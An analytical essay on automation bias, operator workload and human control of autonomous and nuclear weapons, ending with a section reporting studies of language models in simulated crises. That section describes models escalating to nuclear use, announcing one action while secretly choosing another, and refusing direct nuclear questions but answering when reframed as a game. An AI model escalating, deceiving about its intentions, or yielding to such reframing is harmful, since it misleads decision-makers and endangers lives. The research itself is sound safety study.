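*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was correct or incorrect at random, and could change their answer. When the adviser was an AI, the people who knew least about AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most.

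People with a little knowledge seem the easiest to sway, which is a reason to train operators properly or not rely on them much. But changing an answer is sensible if the advice is right, so these percentages don't measure mistakes. The journal version appeared in 2024. The newer work by Kahn and colleagues is more useful here because it tested future officers and counted how often they followed wrong advice.

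They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 percent. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers if the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the comparison group barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

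This finding supports the case for having operators approve strikes, but it doesn't establish that military training made the difference. The cadets all attended an American academy, took the survey three years after the comparison group and knew more about AI. They also did better during practice, getting 77 percent right compared with 52 percent, though the estimates adjust for this. None of the cadets had spent ten hours watching a screen before the survey, as an operator might before approving a strike.

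Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This probably exaggerates how much participants distrusted the AI. The number of trials is about what one would expect if it included rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's correct answer. A participant who was right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected good advice.

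People did much worse when they had no way to check. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight aerial images in about five seconds, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember which it was. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they then decided whether to fire a simulated missile. In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 to 54 percent. In the second, with 423 people, they reversed it 67 percent of the time, and accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent.

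Holbrook and colleagues didn't intend their study to resemble a real targeting job, and deferring to someone who may have a better memory isn't foolish. Still, the contrast with the cadets suggests that being able to check matters a great deal. Confirming this would require an experiment with the same people and the same targets, with and without a second source.

Some of this influence has little to do with machines. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes 62 American cadets who spent three months working with either a robot or a human adviser, then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Most of them changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians. The study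 had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But replacing the software with a human analyst may not make operators more independent.

Experience only partly protects people from accepting a machine's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a medical review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with what they believed was an AI's assessment. The first ten assessments were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. An operator whose vehicle has been right for weeks could similarly accept its errors.

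In a radiography experiment published in 2025, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, diagnostic accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. On those figures, if every mistake were equally bad, the AI would have to be wrong more than about 74 percent of the time to do more harm than good. In a strike, killing a child is a worse mistake than missing a tank, because it can't be undone, whereas the tank can often be attacked later.

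Operators also get tired. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) tested people looking for undersea threats, a task similar to overseeing an uncrewed submarine. Software that pointed out possible targets didn't improve their performance when they were alert. When they were tired, it may have kept their detection from getting worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A rule that lets operators fire whenever they feel sure would therefore be a poor safeguard when they are tired.

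### One operator and eight vehicles

Suppose one operator supervises eight vehicles, and each vehicle sends 15 attack requests an hour. The operator has 30 seconds for each of the 120 requests if they do nothing else. With sixteen vehicles, they have 15 seconds for each of 240 requests. If radio calls, route changes and breakdowns take up half the operator's time, those times fall to 15 and 7.5 seconds.

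Even these averages are too optimistic, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. Suppose requests arrive at random and a proper check takes *s* = 20 seconds. If the operator spends a share *u* of the hour checking, queueing theory gives an average wait of *us* / [2(1 − *u*)] before a check begins.

| Vehicles | Requests an hour | Seconds available for each | Share of the hour spent checking | Average wait |
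|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 8 | 120 | 30 | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 10 | 150 | 24 | 83% | 50 seconds |
| 16 | 240 | 15 | 133% | Keeps growing |

Adding two vehicles to the original eight more than doubles the wait. With sixteen, the operator needs 80 minutes to answer the requests that arrive in an hour. After one hour, 60 requests are still in the queue, and a new one has to wait 20 minutes, by which time the target tank has probably left. In a real battle, the waits would be even longer, because several vehicles would often see the same enemy at once.

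An overloaded operator can let requests expire or check them less carefully. Operators will be under pressure to check less carefully, because commanders will notice missed targets but nobody will see the harm from weaker checks until a strike goes wrong.

The operator may also be doing another job at the same time. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers fighter pilots who supervise armed drones while flying. A pilot who is given targets in quick succession might not notice that one is a civilian aircraft. In 2012, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* already described a high mental load on the operators of uncrewed systems, and criticized the Pentagon for rushing such systems to war without enough training.

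Software can reduce the work as well as add to it. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven software, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. That leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake, though many of the 2,000 were presumably passing information along rather than questioning it.

Outsiders often can't tell how much time operators get. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli program that listed suspected fighters in Gaza, claimed officers had only seconds to check each name. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the program's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders had made much of the decision before any officer looked at a name.

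### A formality or a safeguard

On one reading, approval tends to become a formality that protects everyone except the operator. The army can say that a human made the decision, the manufacturer can say that the software only gave advice, and the person who pressed the button gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

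The reprimand recommended for the Patriot director fits this description. So does Hawley's account of "positive human control", which the Pentagon has long required of air-defence systems without clearly defining it. In his experience, officials would claim to meet the requirement with little more than a "warm body" at the console. On this reading, requiring a person to approve every shot could make matters worse, because it would reassure the public without stopping many bad strikes.

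On another view, a person who approves a strike can really decide if armies provide the staff, testing and time this requires. Armies could give each operator fewer vehicles, test displays on tired soldiers before buying them, and have operators classify the target before the software reveals its own answer. Holbrook and colleagues similarly suggest a period of deliberation before the advice arrives, because it has reduced overtrust in other settings. Armies could also let operators delay any shot without explaining why, since delay is less risky when the tank has no crew to protect.

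The main difficulty with having each operator supervise fewer vehicles is that it takes more people. To run 64 vehicles around the clock in eight-hour shifts, an army needs 24 operators if each supervises eight vehicles, and 48 if each supervises four. That increase would be hard to accept for an army that bought robots because it was short of soldiers. Incentives also matter, because under Ukraine's points system an operator who often says "wait" may leave the unit worse off.

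Approval rates alone can't show whether an operator really decides. If six of the 120 requests in an hour are wrong, a perfect operator approves 114. An operator who rejects six at random also approves 114, but catches an average of only 0.3 wrong requests an hour. An operator who approves everything has an approval rate only five percentage points above the perfect operator's.

An army could test whether operators really decide by planting false strike requests among the real ones in an exercise, much as airports test X-ray screeners with fake images of weapons. It would have to count how many false requests operators reject and how many valid ones they approve when overseeing four, eight and sixteen vehicles. About 100 planted requests for each number of vehicles would give the share of false requests caught to within ten percentage points. The exercise should last long enough for operators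 to get tired and come to trust the software.

None of the experiments above varied the number of vehicles, so they can't show whether operators miss false requests because they have too much to do. If operators caught most of the false requests with four vehicles but few with sixteen, the workload would be the problem, and armies could fix it. If they caught few even with four vehicles, a good display and plenty of time, approval would be mostly a formality. The cadets' results do suggest that people with time and a way to check can catch most of a machine's mistakes, at least in a short test.

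An exercise can't show whether operators feel free to refuse in a war. For that, investigators would need records of how long each approval took, how often operators delayed or refused, and what happened to their careers afterwards. They should also check whether the people punished after bad strikes were the ones who had set the number of vehicles and the time allowed. The Senate committee's proposal to collect data on failures and near misses would supply some of this if the Pentagon also recorded strikes that operators stopped.

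## Decisions to go to war and to use nuclear weapons

Many people who would let a robot fire at a tank by itself still want humans to make strategic decisions. One reason is that an army can plant false strike requests in an exercise and count how many its operators catch, but nobody can test a decision to start a nuclear war that way. The American government, for example, allows weapons that choose their own targets under Directive 3000.09, but its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

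### Why strategic decisions are different

If a robot mistakes a school bus for a tank and kills the passengers, its army can withdraw every robot with the same software that evening so that the others don't make the same mistake. But nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch, and the country it is heading for may fire its own missiles before it lands.

There are also too few cases to learn from. Engineers can drive tanks past a camera thousands of times, but no two countries have ever fought a nuclear war with each other. Engineers can simulate attacks, but only the kinds they have thought of. By the same arithmetic as for the Fort Knox vehicles, a government would have to run its warning system for about 3,000 years without a false report of an attack to be reasonably sure that such reports happen less than once in 1,000 years. Even at one false report per 1,000 years, a system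 used for 50 years would have about a 5 percent chance of producing at least one.

Strategic decisions are also political. No sensor can tell a government whether to defend an ally at the risk of losing its own cities, because the answer depends on what people value and how much they will risk for it, not only on facts such as whether a shape is a tank or a tractor. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) quotes a 1970s IBM training document's warning that a computer "can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. Accountability means less after a nuclear war, when there may be no courts or elections, but a leader who may die in that war has a reason for caution that software lacks.

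A decision to fire can also become a strategic one. Turner suggested stationing armed uncrewed submarines at the mouth of Kola Bay, which Russian submarines carrying nuclear missiles also use. If an uncrewed vessel sank one of them, Russia might conclude that an enemy was trying to destroy its nuclear forces, even though no government had decided to do so. So even someone who cares only about strategic decisions has a reason to keep autonomous weapons away from nuclear ones.

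### Pledges to keep humans in control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that this was the two countries' first such statement. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point.

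The United States, Britain and France had promised more in 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They said they would keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. If software reports to a president that 200 missiles are on their way and recommends one of three responses, the president still decides, which satisfies the Biden–Xi statement. The word "informing" in the 2022 paper seems to require a person to control the assessment as well.

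*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made some form of this commitment: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

The US defence authorisation act for 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The section also protects the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The statement guides the Pentagon but carries no penalty.

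Governments seem to have added little since then. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a 2026 War on the Rocks interview, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call the previous two years' progress on pledges modest, and their example is still the Biden–Xi statement. They say nuclear AI is a lower priority at the Pentagon for now, though work continues on using AI to protect nuclear command systems from hackers. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments still have to turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. One such safeguard might forbid a launch based on evidence from only one type of sensor.

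These safeguards are becoming more urgent because the United States is modernising its nuclear command system. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) notes that American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track missiles, and that AI could change how they process, verify and present the information.

None of these pledges includes a way to verify that a state is keeping its promise. No foreign inspector examines the software or watches the people who use it. A state could also technically keep its promise by giving an officer 20 seconds to approve whatever the computer recommends, and the officer might approve it because of automation bias. The pledges also cover only nuclear weapons. An automatic gun that returned fire across a border could start a conventional war before either government had decided to fight one.

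### The argument for an automated response

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argue that the United States may have to let software order a nuclear response. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

1. To deter an attack, the United States must be able to detect it, choose a response and send the orders before the attack destroys its leaders or their communications.
2. The time for this is shrinking. Soviet bombers needed hours to arrive, land-based missiles about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile might take six.
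3. An enemy that thinks the president can't respond in time may be tempted to strike first.
4. The president could therefore choose in advance how to answer each kind of attack, and software would detect the attack, pick the matching response and order it.

The proposal resembles the commander's order to the six robots in the valley, since in both cases a person sets the limits and the machine acts within them. Anyone who accepts the commander's order as human control needs a further reason to say that nobody has decided under the proposal. But the commander's order covers one valley for two hours, while the president's would last for years and cover crises that nobody had foreseen.

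Lowther and McGiffin also compare their proposal with three alternatives. The United States could build mobile missiles that survive a first strike, attack first when intelligence shows an enemy preparing to, or station missiles so close to its rivals that they face the same time pressure and agree to negotiate. Automation looks less reckless next to a policy of attacking first. Lowther and McGiffin admit that AI is "no panacea" and that, unlike Go, nuclear war offers no repeated games to learn from. They say their main concern is the shrinking time to decide, whichever solution the country chooses.

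O'Brien disputes that leaders' time to decide is shrinking. He says Russia's Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower over a long path than an ordinary ballistic missile, which would give leaders more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo can't reach bases far inland, and submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington from off the coast for decades. The six-minute figure also applies only at short range. A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers about 540 kilometres in that time, so it would have to come from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly near its target.

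That threat is still real, but there are simpler ways to deal with it. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, backup communications and restoring in-flight refuelling to the president's aircraft. Like British submarines, American ones could also carry a letter of last resort with instructions for their commanders if the government is destroyed. The missile submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack, so the United States could still respond after more than six minutes.

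O'Brien also doubts that the software would have reliable information. In Go, both players can see where every stone is, but an enemy would deceive, jam or destroy the sensors that supply a nuclear warning system. He concedes that people would struggle with missing data too. But a person who doesn't know what is happening can wait, and software that waited whenever its data were uncertain would not solve the problem of speed.

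### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", in the 1980s. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz write, in an article published in Bulgarian by Fakti.bg, that it monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator if it couldn't reach the leadership. Lowther and McGiffin quote David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, which describes the launch as "ultrafast and automated" once the leaders had given the order. They add that the leaders were meant to activate Perimeter only if they feared losing control of their forces, and that a former commander of Russia's missile forces has said it has been improved and still works.

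Perimeter is therefore better evidence for letting a junior officer decide than for letting software decide. Hoffman also reports that the Soviet leadership considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

Perimeter also waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, while Lowther and McGiffin's system would respond to missiles still in the air. A false warning doesn't cause explosions, so a system that waits for them is much less likely to start a war by mistake. It may also make leaders more patient, because they know their forces can retaliate if they hold back and the warning turns out to be real. This is a good argument for a system like Perimeter, but not for one that reacts to a warning.

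A government could also use an automated system to make threats. Schwartz and Horowitz gave more than 100 British MPs and over 1,000 members of the public a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. In some versions people controlled the strike, and in others an automated system did. According to Fakti.bg, when the system was automated, members of the public were over 13 percent more likely to believe the threat, and the MPs were about 9 percent more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. Automation probably didn't change most participants' positions, and answering a survey is much easier than abandoning an ally. But the result gives governments a reason to claim that they have automated their weapons even if they haven't, so inspectors would have to deal with false claims of automation as well as false denials.

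### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the satellite warning.

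His doubts made sense because, as with detecting military vehicles on a busy road, any one alarm is probably false when real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Software could also account for this, but someone would first have to estimate the chance of an attack, which changes with politics.

The case shows that a warning system can be wrong about an attack and that a person can notice the error. A system that launched on satellite warnings alone would have started a nuclear war that night. But software required to wait for radar confirmation would not have launched, and neither would Perimeter, which had to detect explosions first.

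One case can't show how often people get such decisions right. Petrov later suggested that other officers, trained to follow orders, might have passed the warning on as real. That alone would not have launched anything, because his superiors would still have had to decide. The crew of the Vincennes faced a less complicated question and got it wrong. Schwartz and Horowitz mention several other Cold War false alarms that human judgement stopped, which strengthens the case for leaving such decisions to people. But if that judgement had failed, there might have been no one left to write the history, so the record would look good even if people were unreliable.

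### Whether uncrewed vehicles make war likelier

Even if people make every strategic decision, uncrewed vehicles may change what they decide. Leaders who don't have to justify soldiers' deaths may send machines where they would not send a crew. But a country that loses only a machine is under less pressure to retaliate.

There is some evidence for the second effect. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying that the deaths it would cause were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In December 2016 the Chinese navy seized a small American underwater vehicle in the South China Sea and returned it within a week. The two governments would probably not have stayed so calm about a captured submarine crew. But both vehicles were unarmed. An invasion by crewless tanks would still kill people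 and take land, so the country they attacked would have strong reason to fight back.

Uncrewed vehicles could make each hostile encounter less likely to lead to war while also making encounters more frequent. As an invented example, suppose that crewed vehicles have ten hostile encounters a year, each with a 2 percent chance of leading to war. The chance of war that year is then about 18 percent. If uncrewed vehicles reduce the chance per encounter to 0.5 percent but have 30 encounters a year, the yearly chance falls to about 14 percent. With 60 encounters, it rises to about 26 percent. A finding that the loss of a drone provokes less retaliation therefore doesn't settle whether drones make war less likely.

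In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had teams of national security professionals play through similar crises in which some lost a crewed aircraft and others lost a drone. The teams that lost a drone generally retaliated with less force. But the players didn't have to face voters or grieving families, and the result concerns aircraft, not tanks or submarines.

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND describe a wargame about a crisis in East Asia in which the United States, China and their neighbours had many autonomous weapons. The speed of the machines' decisions led to escalation that players had not intended. The researchers also suggested that crewed forces may deter better, because replacing them with machines can look like a weaker commitment. NATO soldiers in Estonia, for example, deter Russia partly because killing them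 would draw their own countries into the war. Uncrewed tanks would deter it less, because losing them matters less.

The RAND game was a single exploratory exercise with imagined technology, so it can suggest how a crisis might escalate, but not how often that would happen. It doesn't contradict Lin-Greenberg's findings, because his drones had human operators, while the weapons in the RAND game made some decisions themselves. Uncrewed vehicles may calm a crisis when people operate them, but speed it up when they have no operator.

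### Language models in simulated crises

The pledges would forbid a language model to order a nuclear strike, but a leader's staff could still ask one for an assessment or a list of options. Jensen and colleagues summarise two earlier studies that put language models in the place of national leaders. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated, often suddenly, in wargames among invented countries, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, though that game had no nuclear options.

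In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

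| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic strikes | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident worsened an already extreme choice. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side backed down only about a quarter of the time.

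GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A model that seems restrained without a deadline may therefore behave very differently under time pressure. Payne notes that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. The models were also playing characters, some described as willing to take risks, in games that someone had to win. No humans played the same games, so we can't tell whether people would have done better.

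Jensen and colleagues gave eight models a simpler test. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of answers, but every model recommended an actual strike in less than 2 percent. They recommended nuclear options 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States.

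These models look much more restrained than Payne's, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Payne counted whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. The models in Jensen's study also chose from five options and faced no opponent. Since the researchers didn't ask human experts the same questions, the study can't show whether the models were too aggressive. Some of the differences between countries may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies.

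The wording of a prompt can affect whether a language model recommends a nuclear strike as much as the crisis it describes. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the last move in a ten-round contest between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Only the language varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Refusing a direct question is a weak safeguard, because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game.

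Inconsistent answers may be the most serious problem for a leader who asks a model for advice. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, someone who asks it five times has a 67 percent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. An aide who wanted to make a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one, then show the president only that answer.
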